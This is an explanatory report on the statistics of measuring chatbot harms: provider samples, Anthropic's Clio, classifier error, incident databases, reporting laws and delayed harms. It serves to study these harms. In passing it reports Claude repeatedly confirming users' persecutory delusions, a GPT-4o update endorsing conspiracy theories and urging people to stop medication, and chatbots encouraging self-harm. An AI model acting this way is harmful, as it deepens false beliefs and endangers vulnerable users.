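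Enterprise messages would show harms at work, such as faulty code, bad legal advice or unfair treatment of job applicants. ConductAtlas notes that separate customer agreements cover these messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, also excludes Codex, the company's coding agent, and says that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier study's data as a "representative sample" of conversations. That may be nearly true for common uses but quite wrong for rare harms. Suppose that 300,000 of a million conversations are about writing and 1,000 involve a serious harm. If the exclusions remove 100,000 conversations, including 20,000 about writing and 500 of the harmful ones, the share about writing rises only from 30% to 31%, but the harmful share falls from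 0.10% to 0.056%.

Deletions can also create a false trend if a provider draws its sample long after people wrote the messages. Suppose users delete 3% of harmful conversations and 1% of others each month. After 18 months, 58% of the harmful ones and 83% of the others remain. A rare harm whose true rate never changed would then seem to have risen by more than 40% since the oldest month.

### Users, conversations or messages

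A provider can report the share of users, conversations or messages that show signs of harm, and this choice can change which harm looks more common. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a week. Of these, 990 have five conversations of four messages each. The other ten are emotionally dependent on the chatbot and have 50 conversations of 40 messages each. Twenty of the 990 also write a single message each about suicide.

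| Unit | Total | Share from dependent users | Share that mention suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Conversations | 5,450 | 9.2% | 0.37% |
| Messages | 39,800 | 50.3% | 0.05% |

Twenty people write about suicide, twice the number who are dependent, but the dependent users send a thousand times as many messages as there are messages about suicide. A company that sampled individual messages could easily miss the 20 people in crisis.

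Phang and colleagues found that emotional content was spread unevenly across real ChatGPT use. Most conversations had little of it, but a small number of users showed it in a large fraction of theirs.

OpenAI has changed the unit it samples. For the 2025 paper, it drew conversations at random and picked one message from each. For the later data, it drew messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight, and it noted that some of the reported shares changed as a result. OpenAI's published topic figures from this sample are all shares of messages, so they can't show how many people discuss a topic. Counting users would fix that, though a count from a single week would still overrepresent long-term users.

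### Harm that builds up over weeks

Some harms aren't visible in any single message. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every few evenings whether she should see her friends or stay in. Each time it tells her it's fine to rest, which is reasonable advice. After three months she has turned down 30 invitations, and her friends have stopped asking. Someone scoring the replies one by one would find nothing wrong with them.

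OpenAI's classifiers, the AI models that label messages, read up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, which is too few to reveal a pattern like this. Researchers couldn't find the pattern in the sample either. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time of the 2025 study, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, so a sample of 100,000 messages a month can include at most about one user in 7,000. Even if the sample included two of the woman's messages, researchers couldn't tell that the same person had written them, because the software separates messages from accounts.

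Providers can follow the same accounts over time. When Phang and colleagues did this, most users' behavior didn't change significantly, but a small group began to show clearly more or fewer signs of emotion. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives had caused the changes.

### Clio and rare harms

Anthropic studies private conversations with Claude through Clio, a system that groups them without requiring staff to read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). An AI model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters, and a model names and describes each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a final check removes any whose description includes private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about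 10% contained private information, but none of the final cluster descriptions did.

The minimum cluster sizes protect privacy but also hide rare harms. Suppose a cluster needs conversations from at least 100 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, a harm that affects one in 100,000 would appear about ten times. Those conversations would either disappear from the results or end up in a larger cluster with a name like "give relationship advice". A more common harm can also be missed if Clio groups conversations by what users ask for. A harm that affects one conversation in 1,000 would appear about 1,000 times, but if it were spread evenly over 50 kinds of request, each kind would include only about 20 cases. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

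Anthropic's safety staff use Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and they can trace results back to accounts. They found and banned a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic may therefore know about harms too rare to appear in its published results.

Those results also depend on how Anthropic draws the sample. In some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues picked random replies by Claude and kept one per conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to be included. In others, they picked conversations directly. In the example with 1,000 users, about half of the conversations in a small sample drawn by reply would come from the ten dependent users, compared with 9% in one drawn by conversation.

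### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to examine 1,499,397 Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated how severe the potential was in each and checked for signs that harm had occurred.

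| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| User severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| User appears to have adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| User appears to have acted against their own values | 0.018% |

In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, typically over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. If the share of software development conversations grew, the overall rate would therefore fall, even if Claude were no safer for people who ask about their relationships.

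Sharma and colleagues think the last two rates in the table are probably too low, because their study examined each conversation in isolation. If a user sends a message that Claude drafted and later regrets it, the study can detect the regret only if the user mentions it in the same conversation. Someone who stops using Claude because of what happened would never be counted as harmed. The rates also describe only Claude. Other chatbots attract different users and respond to them differently.

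In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model wrongly removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential or risk factors such as vulnerability. This proportion may have been different in the main study, because the test used only conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The small model kept about 22% of these, compared with 7% of conversations in the main study.

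Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 rated conversations to look for a trend from late 2024 to late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Some of this could reflect a change in who gives ratings. Suppose that each month users rate 100 disempowering conversations and 9,900 others, and that most of the other ratings are complaints about mistakes. If a better model makes fewer mistakes and the other ratings fall by half, the disempowering share rises from 1% to about 2%, even though users still rate 100 such conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider this one of several possible explanations. A shift toward riskier subjects can't explain the whole increase, because rates also rose within those subjects.

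### Public and donated chats

Researchers outside these companies often rely on conversations that users have agreed to share. Two public collections are WildChat, from people who got free access to a chatbot, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where visitors try out different models. Tamkin and colleagues compared both with Claude's conversations. Programming was common in all three, but WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test the models' limits, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content.

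An estimate from LMSYS-Chat-1M of how often chatbot users want hateful text would probably be too high. The same dataset might understate private distress, since people may not confide in a chatbot when they know strangers could read the conversation. OpenAI checked its classifiers against human judgments on WildChat conversations, and the classifiers may be less accurate on conversations that people expected to stay private.

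People can also donate their chat histories to researchers. A donated history can show months of one person's use, which would reveal the woman's 30 refused invitations. But people know what their conversations contain when they decide whether to donate. Someone may donate because they blame a chatbot for a breakdown, or decline because they are ashamed of what they wrote. Excerpts that users post online, which an earlier study of Replika relied on, are probably even less typical because people tend to post the most striking exchanges.

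### Classifier errors

Even when a harmful conversation is in the sample, a classifier still has to recognize it. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.1% of a million conversations are harmful and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, or about 8%, are really harmful. The general formula is:

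**real share of flagged cases = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))**

The classifier flags 1.09% of all conversations, about eleven times the true prevalence. An analyst can correct for this using the classifier's error rates, but must know them very precisely. If the analyst believed the specificity was 98.95% when it was actually 99%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.044%, less than half the true figure.

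False alarms could also inflate the disempowerment study's estimates. The study reports severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. If the larger model had wrongly given this rating to just 1% of the 110,233 conversations that reached it, that would produce about 1,100 false alarms. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of severity 96% of the time, but 50 conversations are far too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. The cluster descriptions suggest that many of the severe cases are real, but they don't show what proportion.

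These mistakes are measurement error, which adds to selection bias and can hide it. In the earlier example, exclusions removed half of the harmful conversations and left 500 in a sample of 900,000. The same classifier would flag 450 of these and 8,995 harmless ones. Together they make up 1.05% of the sample, slightly below the 1.09% it would flag with nothing excluded, so the loss of half the harmful conversations would be easy to miss. Reviewers could read every flagged conversation, discard the false alarms and adjust for the 10% of harmful ones that the classifier misses. Their estimate of the harm rate would then be 0.056%, which is correct for the sample but only a little over half the true rate.

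## Which harms become incident reports, and what the counts can show

Because incident databases don't depend on a provider's sample of conversations, they can include harms involving deleted chats, banned accounts or people who never used the system, provided that someone noticed the harm and made it public. Most harms are never made public, and some kinds are much less likely to be than others, so even a database with thousands of entries can be a poor guide to which harms are common.

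### Six filters

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass to reach a public database:

- detection: someone is able to notice the harm
- attribution: someone recognizes that an AI system contributed to it
- recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives
- disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it
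- capture: the database picks up the report
- scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident

The table gives made-up pass rates for a driverless car crash on a public street and for a chatbot dependency that develops over a year. Each rate is the share of harms that pass a filter, out of those that passed all the earlier ones, so multiplying the rates gives the share that pass every filter.

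| Filter | Public crash | Slow dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capture | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Scope | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All six | 47% | 0.06% |

If 10,000 crashes and 10,000 cases of dependency occurred, the database would list about 4,700 of the crashes and six of the dependency cases. If it listed equal numbers of the two, dependency would actually be almost 800 times as common as crashes.

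Improving one filter wouldn't help much. If everyone with a record of a dependency reported it, the disclosure rate would rise from 0.2 to 1.0, but only 0.3% of dependencies would reach the database. Even if attribution, disclosure and capture all rose to 0.9, only 5.5% would reach it.

Nobody knows what share of each kind of harm becomes an incident report, but the way the databases work suggests why the shares would differ. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm "event", and a person can grow more reliant on an AI system over a year without any single event to report. Most of the database's contributors submit articles they happen to read, so a harm that journalists ignore is unlikely to get in. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No applicant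 can afford to challenge it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Social media lets users publicize a harm without a journalist, but this works better for some harms than for others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users complained online that the updated model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The fault seemed to affect everyone, and users could easily show it in a funny or alarming post. A fault that affects only a small group, or that takes months to explain, is much less likely to spread.

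### Accounts from users and from their families

Some harms make people less able to report them. Morrin and colleagues studied accounts of mental harm that a support group, The Human Line Project, collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand ones, mostly from relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians coded what each account mentioned.

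| Mentioned in the account | First-hand | Second-hand | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | +53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | +37.9 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | +28.9 |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% | +2.2 |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% | −16.7 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | −45.8 |

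Loss of insight, which means that people don't recognize that they are ill, appears more often in second-hand accounts. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may be because people who lack insight don't report their own harm, or because families report more severe and visible cases.

The insight figures fit both explanations equally well. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 harmed people lose insight, as the second-hand accounts suggest. If 1% of these people and 5% of the others report their own cases, there will be 6 first-hand accounts with loss of insight and 20 without, so the first-hand figure will be 23%, close to the actual 22%. But if 22% is the true rate, families would produce the higher second-hand figure if they were about five times as likely to report a case with loss of insight as one without.

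Hospital admissions appear at almost the same rate in second-hand and first-hand accounts, which is partial evidence that families did not mainly report the most severe cases. With so few accounts, though, the true second-hand rate could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points below the first-hand rate to 14 points above it. Four of the second-hand accounts also describe suicides, which nobody can report first-hand.

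The questions on the form also affect the counts. The form for second-hand accounts didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains why so few of these accounts mention one. It did ask directly whether the person had become isolated, which may account for much of the 54-point gap for isolation. It didn't ask directly about insight, so the form is a less likely explanation for the gap there. Part of the insight gap probably exists because a person who is still convinced that a chatbot has revealed a secret mission won't see any harm to report.

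Families seldom see the conversations, which may be why only one second-hand account mentions a chatbot encouraging harm, compared with 20 first-hand accounts. Any combined figure therefore depends on who sends in the reports. Isolation appears in 56.8% of the 185 accounts, but the figure would be about 44% if there were three first-hand accounts for every second-hand one.

### News reports compared with mandatory reports

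Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based database against a nearly complete count. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AIID, which listed 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The average delay in reporting them was 170 days.

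The comparison began in January 2019. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54% of months, while California received as many as 22 collision reports in a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting didn't produce a significant correlation either.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months in each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated". The two series agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. They summarized this with kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

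**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

The result was 0.062. An analyst using only the AIID would have learned almost nothing about which phase the California reports were in.

This test was somewhat biased against the database, because the 75 incidents appear to include some involving Teslas under human supervision and some outside California, neither of which belongs in the state's count. The paper also describes the comparison as covering 85 months, although its dates span only 74.

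Small counts would weaken the correlation between news stories and collisions even if the probability of reporting never changed. If a state averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered one collision in 15 at random, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The real correlation was lower, so chance may not explain all of the mismatch.

Reading the incident reports proved more useful than counting them. Abraham and colleagues could use the AIID's articles to identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. These events show when more cars were on the road, but not how dangerous each mile was. The researchers had already analyzed the California data, so a fairer test would use experts who hadn't seen it.

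### Whether a stable bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues accept that databases miss most harms, but argue that trends are more reliable than totals. If a bias stays the same, it cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. The counting identity shows when this works. Dividing one year's records by the previous year's gives:

**change in recorded harms = change in exposure × change in harm per unit of exposure × change in reporting probability**

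Each change is a ratio, so a doubling is 2 and no change is 1. If the reporting probability is 1% in both years, its ratio is 1 and it drops out, so the analyst doesn't need to know what it was. The argument is therefore correct whenever the reporting probability is constant, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

The mix of harms can change even if the pass rates in the table of filters stay the same. Suppose there are 200 crashes and 10,000 cases of dependence in the first year, then 100 crashes and 20,000 cases of dependence in the second.

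| | Harms that occurred | Recorded crashes | Recorded dependencies | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,200 | 93 | 6 | 99 |
| Second year | 20,100 | 47 | 12 | 59 |

The number of harms nearly doubles while the number of records falls by about 40%. Counting each kind of harm separately would solve this problem, but it would leave only 6 and 12 dependencies in the database to compare.

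Public attention can also change how likely a harm is to be reported. In early 2026 the AIID published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian published an article calling the post a study. Coverage like this may prompt more victims and journalists to report similar cases, which then enter the database as new incidents.

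Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust for attention in their study of deepfakes by using the number of Google searches for the word. They also adjusted for the availability of deepfake software, measured by how many users had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. After these adjustments, the rise in risk began in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. But people also search for deepfakes because deepfakes have harmed someone, so adjusting for searches can remove part of a real increase.

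A change in who supplies the data can also produce a false trend. Mengesha and colleagues studied Verizon's annual data breach reports, which combine records from many organizations. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while those across the whole financial sector rose by 40%. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organizations contributed records.

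Even if the probability of reporting is constant, an analyst needs a good estimate of exposure. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework*, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless cars covered 57 million miles in the US in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, which implies a 42% fall in crash reports per mile. They reached the 2025 figure by scaling up Waymo's announced mileage, averaging over two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. The fall would be just over 20% using only the higher share and about 54% using only the lower one.

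### Self-harm conversations in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues' case study of self-harm is the most detailed test of this approach on chatbots. They set out to estimate the number of conversations in which a US user sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The table gives the estimates mentioned earlier, where exposure is the number of conversations in which users sought this support.

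| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| All conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 56% of its earlier value. The paper inverts this calculation, printing 3 ÷ 1.7, which would mean a rise to about 1.8 times the earlier value, but its estimates do support its conclusion that harm per conversation fell.

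These estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every company's chatbot. This matters more for the 2025 estimate because ChatGPT's share of users had fallen from about 80% to about 60%. If 35% of the 2025 conversations took place on other chatbots, and these still replied badly 60% of the time, there would have been 5.1 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million, and harm per conversation would have fallen by 29% instead of 44%.

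OpenAI also measured its models' bad replies on deliberately difficult conversations, so in both years the true number of harmful conversations was probably lower than estimated. This wouldn't distort the trend if the test overstated the problem by the same factor for every model, but it would if OpenAI's improvements worked better on the test than in ordinary use, including very long conversations.

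The incident databases suggest a different trend. Mengesha and colleagues used an AI model to search for incidents that matched their question. Matches rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor. If the reporting probability had stayed the same, the AIID counts would mean that harm per conversation doubled, and the OECD counts would mean that it more than tripled. If the estimates in the table are right, the reporting probability rose 3.6-fold in the AIID and 5.8-fold in the OECD monitor.

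A large rise in reporting is plausible. Lawsuits over suicides attracted heavy coverage, and one of the AIID's matches for 2025 was about OpenAI's announcement of how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The databases recorded mostly suicides, lawsuits and general warnings, whereas the estimates cover every bad reply, so serious cases could have become more common while the average reply improved.

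The trend in the databases also depends on what counts as a case. The AIID's 12 matches for 2025 included six about individual people, three safety tests and three stories about wider problems. The count rises from two to six if it includes only individual people, and from two to at least 10,014 if it includes everyone the stories mentioned. In the OECD monitor, removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Under Mengesha and colleagues' search procedure, a year with fewer than three matches supports no conclusion, so by that rule the AIID shows no trend.

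They also ran a simulation to allow for errors in their estimates. It gave a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell or stayed level, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 32% probability that the trend couldn't be classified. But the simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, when an error in exposure affects both estimates equally and cancels out. The real uncertainty is in the share of bad replies across all chatbots, which they didn't examine separately in the simulation.

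ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations probably improved, judging by OpenAI's direct tests of its models on such conversations. The incident counts add little to that evidence and can't show whether other chatbots improved.

### Methods from drug safety

For decades, drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) classifies this as passive surveillance because the regulator waits for reports to arrive. Researchers have several ways of learning from such reports, some better suited to AI incidents than others.

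The most direct approach is to estimate under-reporting. Researchers count every case in one place, for example by reviewing all of a hospital's records, and check how many of those cases the database contains. Suppose a hospital finds 100 patients whose delusions involved a chatbot, and the database lists two of them. The estimated reporting probability is 2%, so each recorded case represents 50 actual cases. But with only two matches, the true probability could be from about 0.2% to 7%, so each recorded case could represent from 14 to about 400.

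This method could work for AI where someone has a nearly complete count, as California does for driverless cars. A hospital's count would still leave out people who never sought care, and the reporting probability estimated from it wouldn't apply to milder harms or to other countries. Researchers would also have to repeat the study whenever publicity or reporting rules changed.

Disproportionality analysis doesn't need a complete count or an estimate of exposure. It asks whether one product's reports involve a particular harm more often than other products' reports do. Here is a hypothetical example:

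| | Self-harm reports | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 70 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 360 |

The usual measure is:

**reporting odds ratio = (X's self-harm reports ÷ X's other reports) ÷ (others' self-harm reports ÷ others' other reports)**

This gives (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (40 ÷ 360), or about 3.9. If X's fame makes all of its harms three times as likely to reach the database, the 30 and the 70 both triple and the ratio doesn't change. It also stays the same if journalists everywhere prefer stories about self-harm. But it rises if a lawsuit draws attention specifically to self-harm involving X. It would also double if X's developer fixed half of the chatbot's other faults, even though self-harm had not become more common.

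A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, not a measure of risk. Dai and colleagues describe a similar use of the US vaccine reporting system, in which officials look for side effects that people report more often than expected, such as heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and then study them further.

Incident databases probably contain too few cases to compare products, since a year yielded only twelve matches, which were spread across all chatbots and included general stories. Dai and colleagues propose collecting individual reports about a single AI system, which would supply more cases, but the results would still depend on who reported. In Morrin and colleagues' data, first-hand accounts involving ChatGPT outnumbered those involving Character.AI by about four to one, while the ratio for second-hand accounts was about 36 to one.

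Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from two lists by looking at how much the lists overlap. Biologists use it to count fish, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many turn up in the next. The formula is:

**estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists**

Capture-recapture estimation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor violate this assumption because both rely heavily on news, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources overlap substantially.

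In a hypothetical case, 100 of 1,000 harms appear in the news. One database picks up 60 of these and the other picks up 80, independently of each other, so 48 appear in both. The formula gives 60 × 80 ÷ 48 = 100, which counts only the harms in the news and misses the other 900. The estimate would be better if the lists drew on different sources, such as hospital records and helpline calls. Researchers would need enough detail to match cases across the lists, though, and privacy rules may prevent them from getting it. The estimate would also still leave out harms that can't reach either list.

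Worst-case bounds avoid assumptions about which harms are missing. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest applying bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski to incident databases. If a database lists 40 of a chatbot's million users as harmed, then at least 0.004% of users were harmed. Without further assumptions, the share could be as high as 100%, because the database contains no information about the other users.

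The range is useful only if the analyst can put bounds on the reporting probability. If between 1% and 20% of harms reach the database, 40 records represent between 200 and 4,000 harmed people. An analyst can also work out how much the reporting probability would have to change to cancel out an apparent trend. Self-harm matches in the AIID rose sixfold while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation rose only if the reporting probability less than doubled. Experts can debate whether it is likely to have doubled without agreeing on its value.

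Of these methods, bounds best reflect what the current databases can support. Disproportionality analysis would become worthwhile if the databases had many more reports for each product. Estimating under-reporting requires a separate, nearly complete count. Capture-recapture with the two main databases would give a precise estimate, but not of the total number of harms.

### What companies have to report

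Laws could make the probability that a harm is reported higher and more stable, as they have for driverless cars. One of the two main reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for certain especially grave cases.

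Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably has little effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and a July 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for classifying and controlling them. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

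The Act's other duty, in Article 55, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It has applied since August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues write that neither duty requires authorities to combine or publish the reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. The 2026 amendment could bring more reports together. Under it, the AI Office will have sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will also receive serious incident reports (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

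The two US state laws are narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to only a handful of companies developing the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the laws cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over AI, and don't require the reports to be made public. They found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

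None of these laws would normally cover a person who loses friends over months of chatbot use, or a doctor whose skills decline. The two state laws would not normally cover a single suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and the EU duties would depend on the provider learning of the death and connecting it to its system. Reporting duties act mainly on the disclosure filter and don't help a provider detect a dependency it has never looked for.

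Gailmard and colleagues warn that vague or very broad reporting rules can discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the system with poor reports. They recommend mandatory reporting for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reporting for lesser harms. The mandatory reports would be better for measuring trends, because the probability that an event is reported varies less under a clear duty. Voluntary reports could reveal new kinds of harm, but their number would rise and fall with publicity.

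Any new reporting duty also changes how likely an incident is to be reported from the day the duty takes effect. If serious incident reports in the EU jump after December 2027, that alone won't show that AI systems have become more dangerous. Analysts will need at least two full years of reports under the same rules before they can compare one year with the next.

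## Harms that take years to appear

Even a strict reporting duty can't cover a harm that nobody has noticed yet. Latency is the time between an exposure and when someone can detect its harm. A text from the US National Academies divides latency into the induction period, which runs from the first exposure until the disease begins, and the time after that before anyone observes the disease.

Suppose that in January a student starts using a chatbot to plan all her essays. By June she can no longer plan one well by herself, but she discovers this only two years later, in an exam that bans chatbots. A test of her planning in June would have revealed the harm about two years sooner, but no test could have found it before it developed.

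Kundi and Hutter (2026) explain in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use* that cancer researchers can seldom tell the two periods apart, and so usually add them together and call the total latency. The paper cites latency estimates for 44 types of cancer that range from 7 to 57 years. Researchers have no comparable estimates for the harms of chatbots.

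### How delay adds to selection

In the earlier example of 100,000 chatbot users, 5% of unharmed users left each month for ordinary reasons. At that rate, 54% of users are still active after a year and 16% after three years. A harm that takes three years to appear will mostly affect people who have already left, even if the harm causes nobody to leave.

People are also less likely to connect a late harm with its cause. Someone who stops sleeping during a week of all-night conversations with a chatbot can easily suspect the chatbot. A man who realizes at 30 that he has few friends may blame his job or a move to a new city, and forget how much time he spent with an AI companion at 26.

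By the time a harm appears, the relevant conversations may be gone. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats stay in an account until the user deletes them. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat that it has already separated from the account, but nobody can link that chat to what later happened to the user. When other businesses build products on its models, OpenAI removes the inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

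These losses multiply, so each percentage in the table is a share of the people remaining from the row above. The first row comes from the example, and the next two are made up.

| | Harm appears after a month | Harm appears after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Still use the chatbot | 95% | 16% |
| Connect the harm to the chatbot and mention it | 50% | 10% |
| Still have their early conversations | 98% | 70% |
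| Provider could trace the harm | 47% | 1.1% |

### Lagging, step by step

Lagging means ignoring exposure in the most recent years because it could not yet have caused the harm being counted. Written as a formula:

**lagged exposure at time t = total exposure up to (t − lag)**

Suppose Maya started using a chatbot in 2023 and a doctor diagnosed her with depression at the end of 2026. She had felt unwell for most of that year and had largely stopped using the chatbot. Tom used it as much as Maya did until the end of 2025, then kept using it and stayed well.

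| Hours of use | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 100 |
| 2024 | 300 | 300 |
| 2025 | 500 | 500 |
| 2026 | 50 | 500 |
| Total with no lag | 950 | 1,400 |
| Total with a one-year lag | 900 | 900 |
| Total with a two-year lag | 400 | 400 |

An analyst using a one-year lag counts only the hours of use more than a year before Maya's diagnosis, both for her and for Tom and everyone else who is still well on the date of her diagnosis. The analyst repeats the comparison for each new diagnosis. With the lag, Maya and Tom have equal exposure, whereas without it Maya would seem to have had much less, only because her illness made her cut down. The lag would also correct the comparison if Maya had instead responded to her first symptoms by talking to the chatbot for 1,500 hours in 2026.

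Lagging fails if people change their behavior earlier than the lag allows for. If Maya had already started cutting down in 2024 because she felt unwell, a one-year lag would leave most of the error. Lagging can also discard the real cause, as it would if a few weeks of conversations in 2026 had made her ill.

Analysts who don't know the latency often try several lags and keep the one that gives the largest effect or fits the data best. *Lagging Exposure Information in Cumulative Exposure-Response Analyses* examines the bias this can cause and the bias from assuming that everyone has the same latency. Choosing the largest effect is particularly risky because one lag will usually give a higher estimate than the others by chance.

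### The 21-year lag in the autoworker study

*Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* used unusually good records to study a harm that can take years to appear. It followed 38,549 workers from three Michigan factories, where oils and other fluids used to cool and lubricate machinery got into the air. By 2015, 53% of the workers had died, including 5,472 from cancer. The researchers estimated each worker's cumulative exposure with a 21-year lag, which excludes the most recent 21 years of exposure.

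The researchers chose the 21-year lag to allow for latency and because of the available data. The job records ended in 1995 and the death records in 2015, so with this lag they didn't need to know what anyone breathed in after 1994.

The lag reduced the healthy worker survivor effect, because leaving in the 21 years before death no longer made a worker seem less exposed than colleagues who stayed. It couldn't correct for earlier departures. For example, if a man was hired in 1950, left in 1960 with breathing trouble and died of cancer in 1990, the lag would exclude any exposure after 1969. He would still have only ten years of exposure, compared with 19 for a colleague hired the same year who never left.

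The researchers list other remaining problems. People who left within three years of being hired never entered the study. For cancers that develop in less than 21 years, the lag may have discarded relevant exposure and made the fluids look safer. The study also counted deaths, which can come years after a diagnosis, and counting only deaths leaves out people whose treatment worked.

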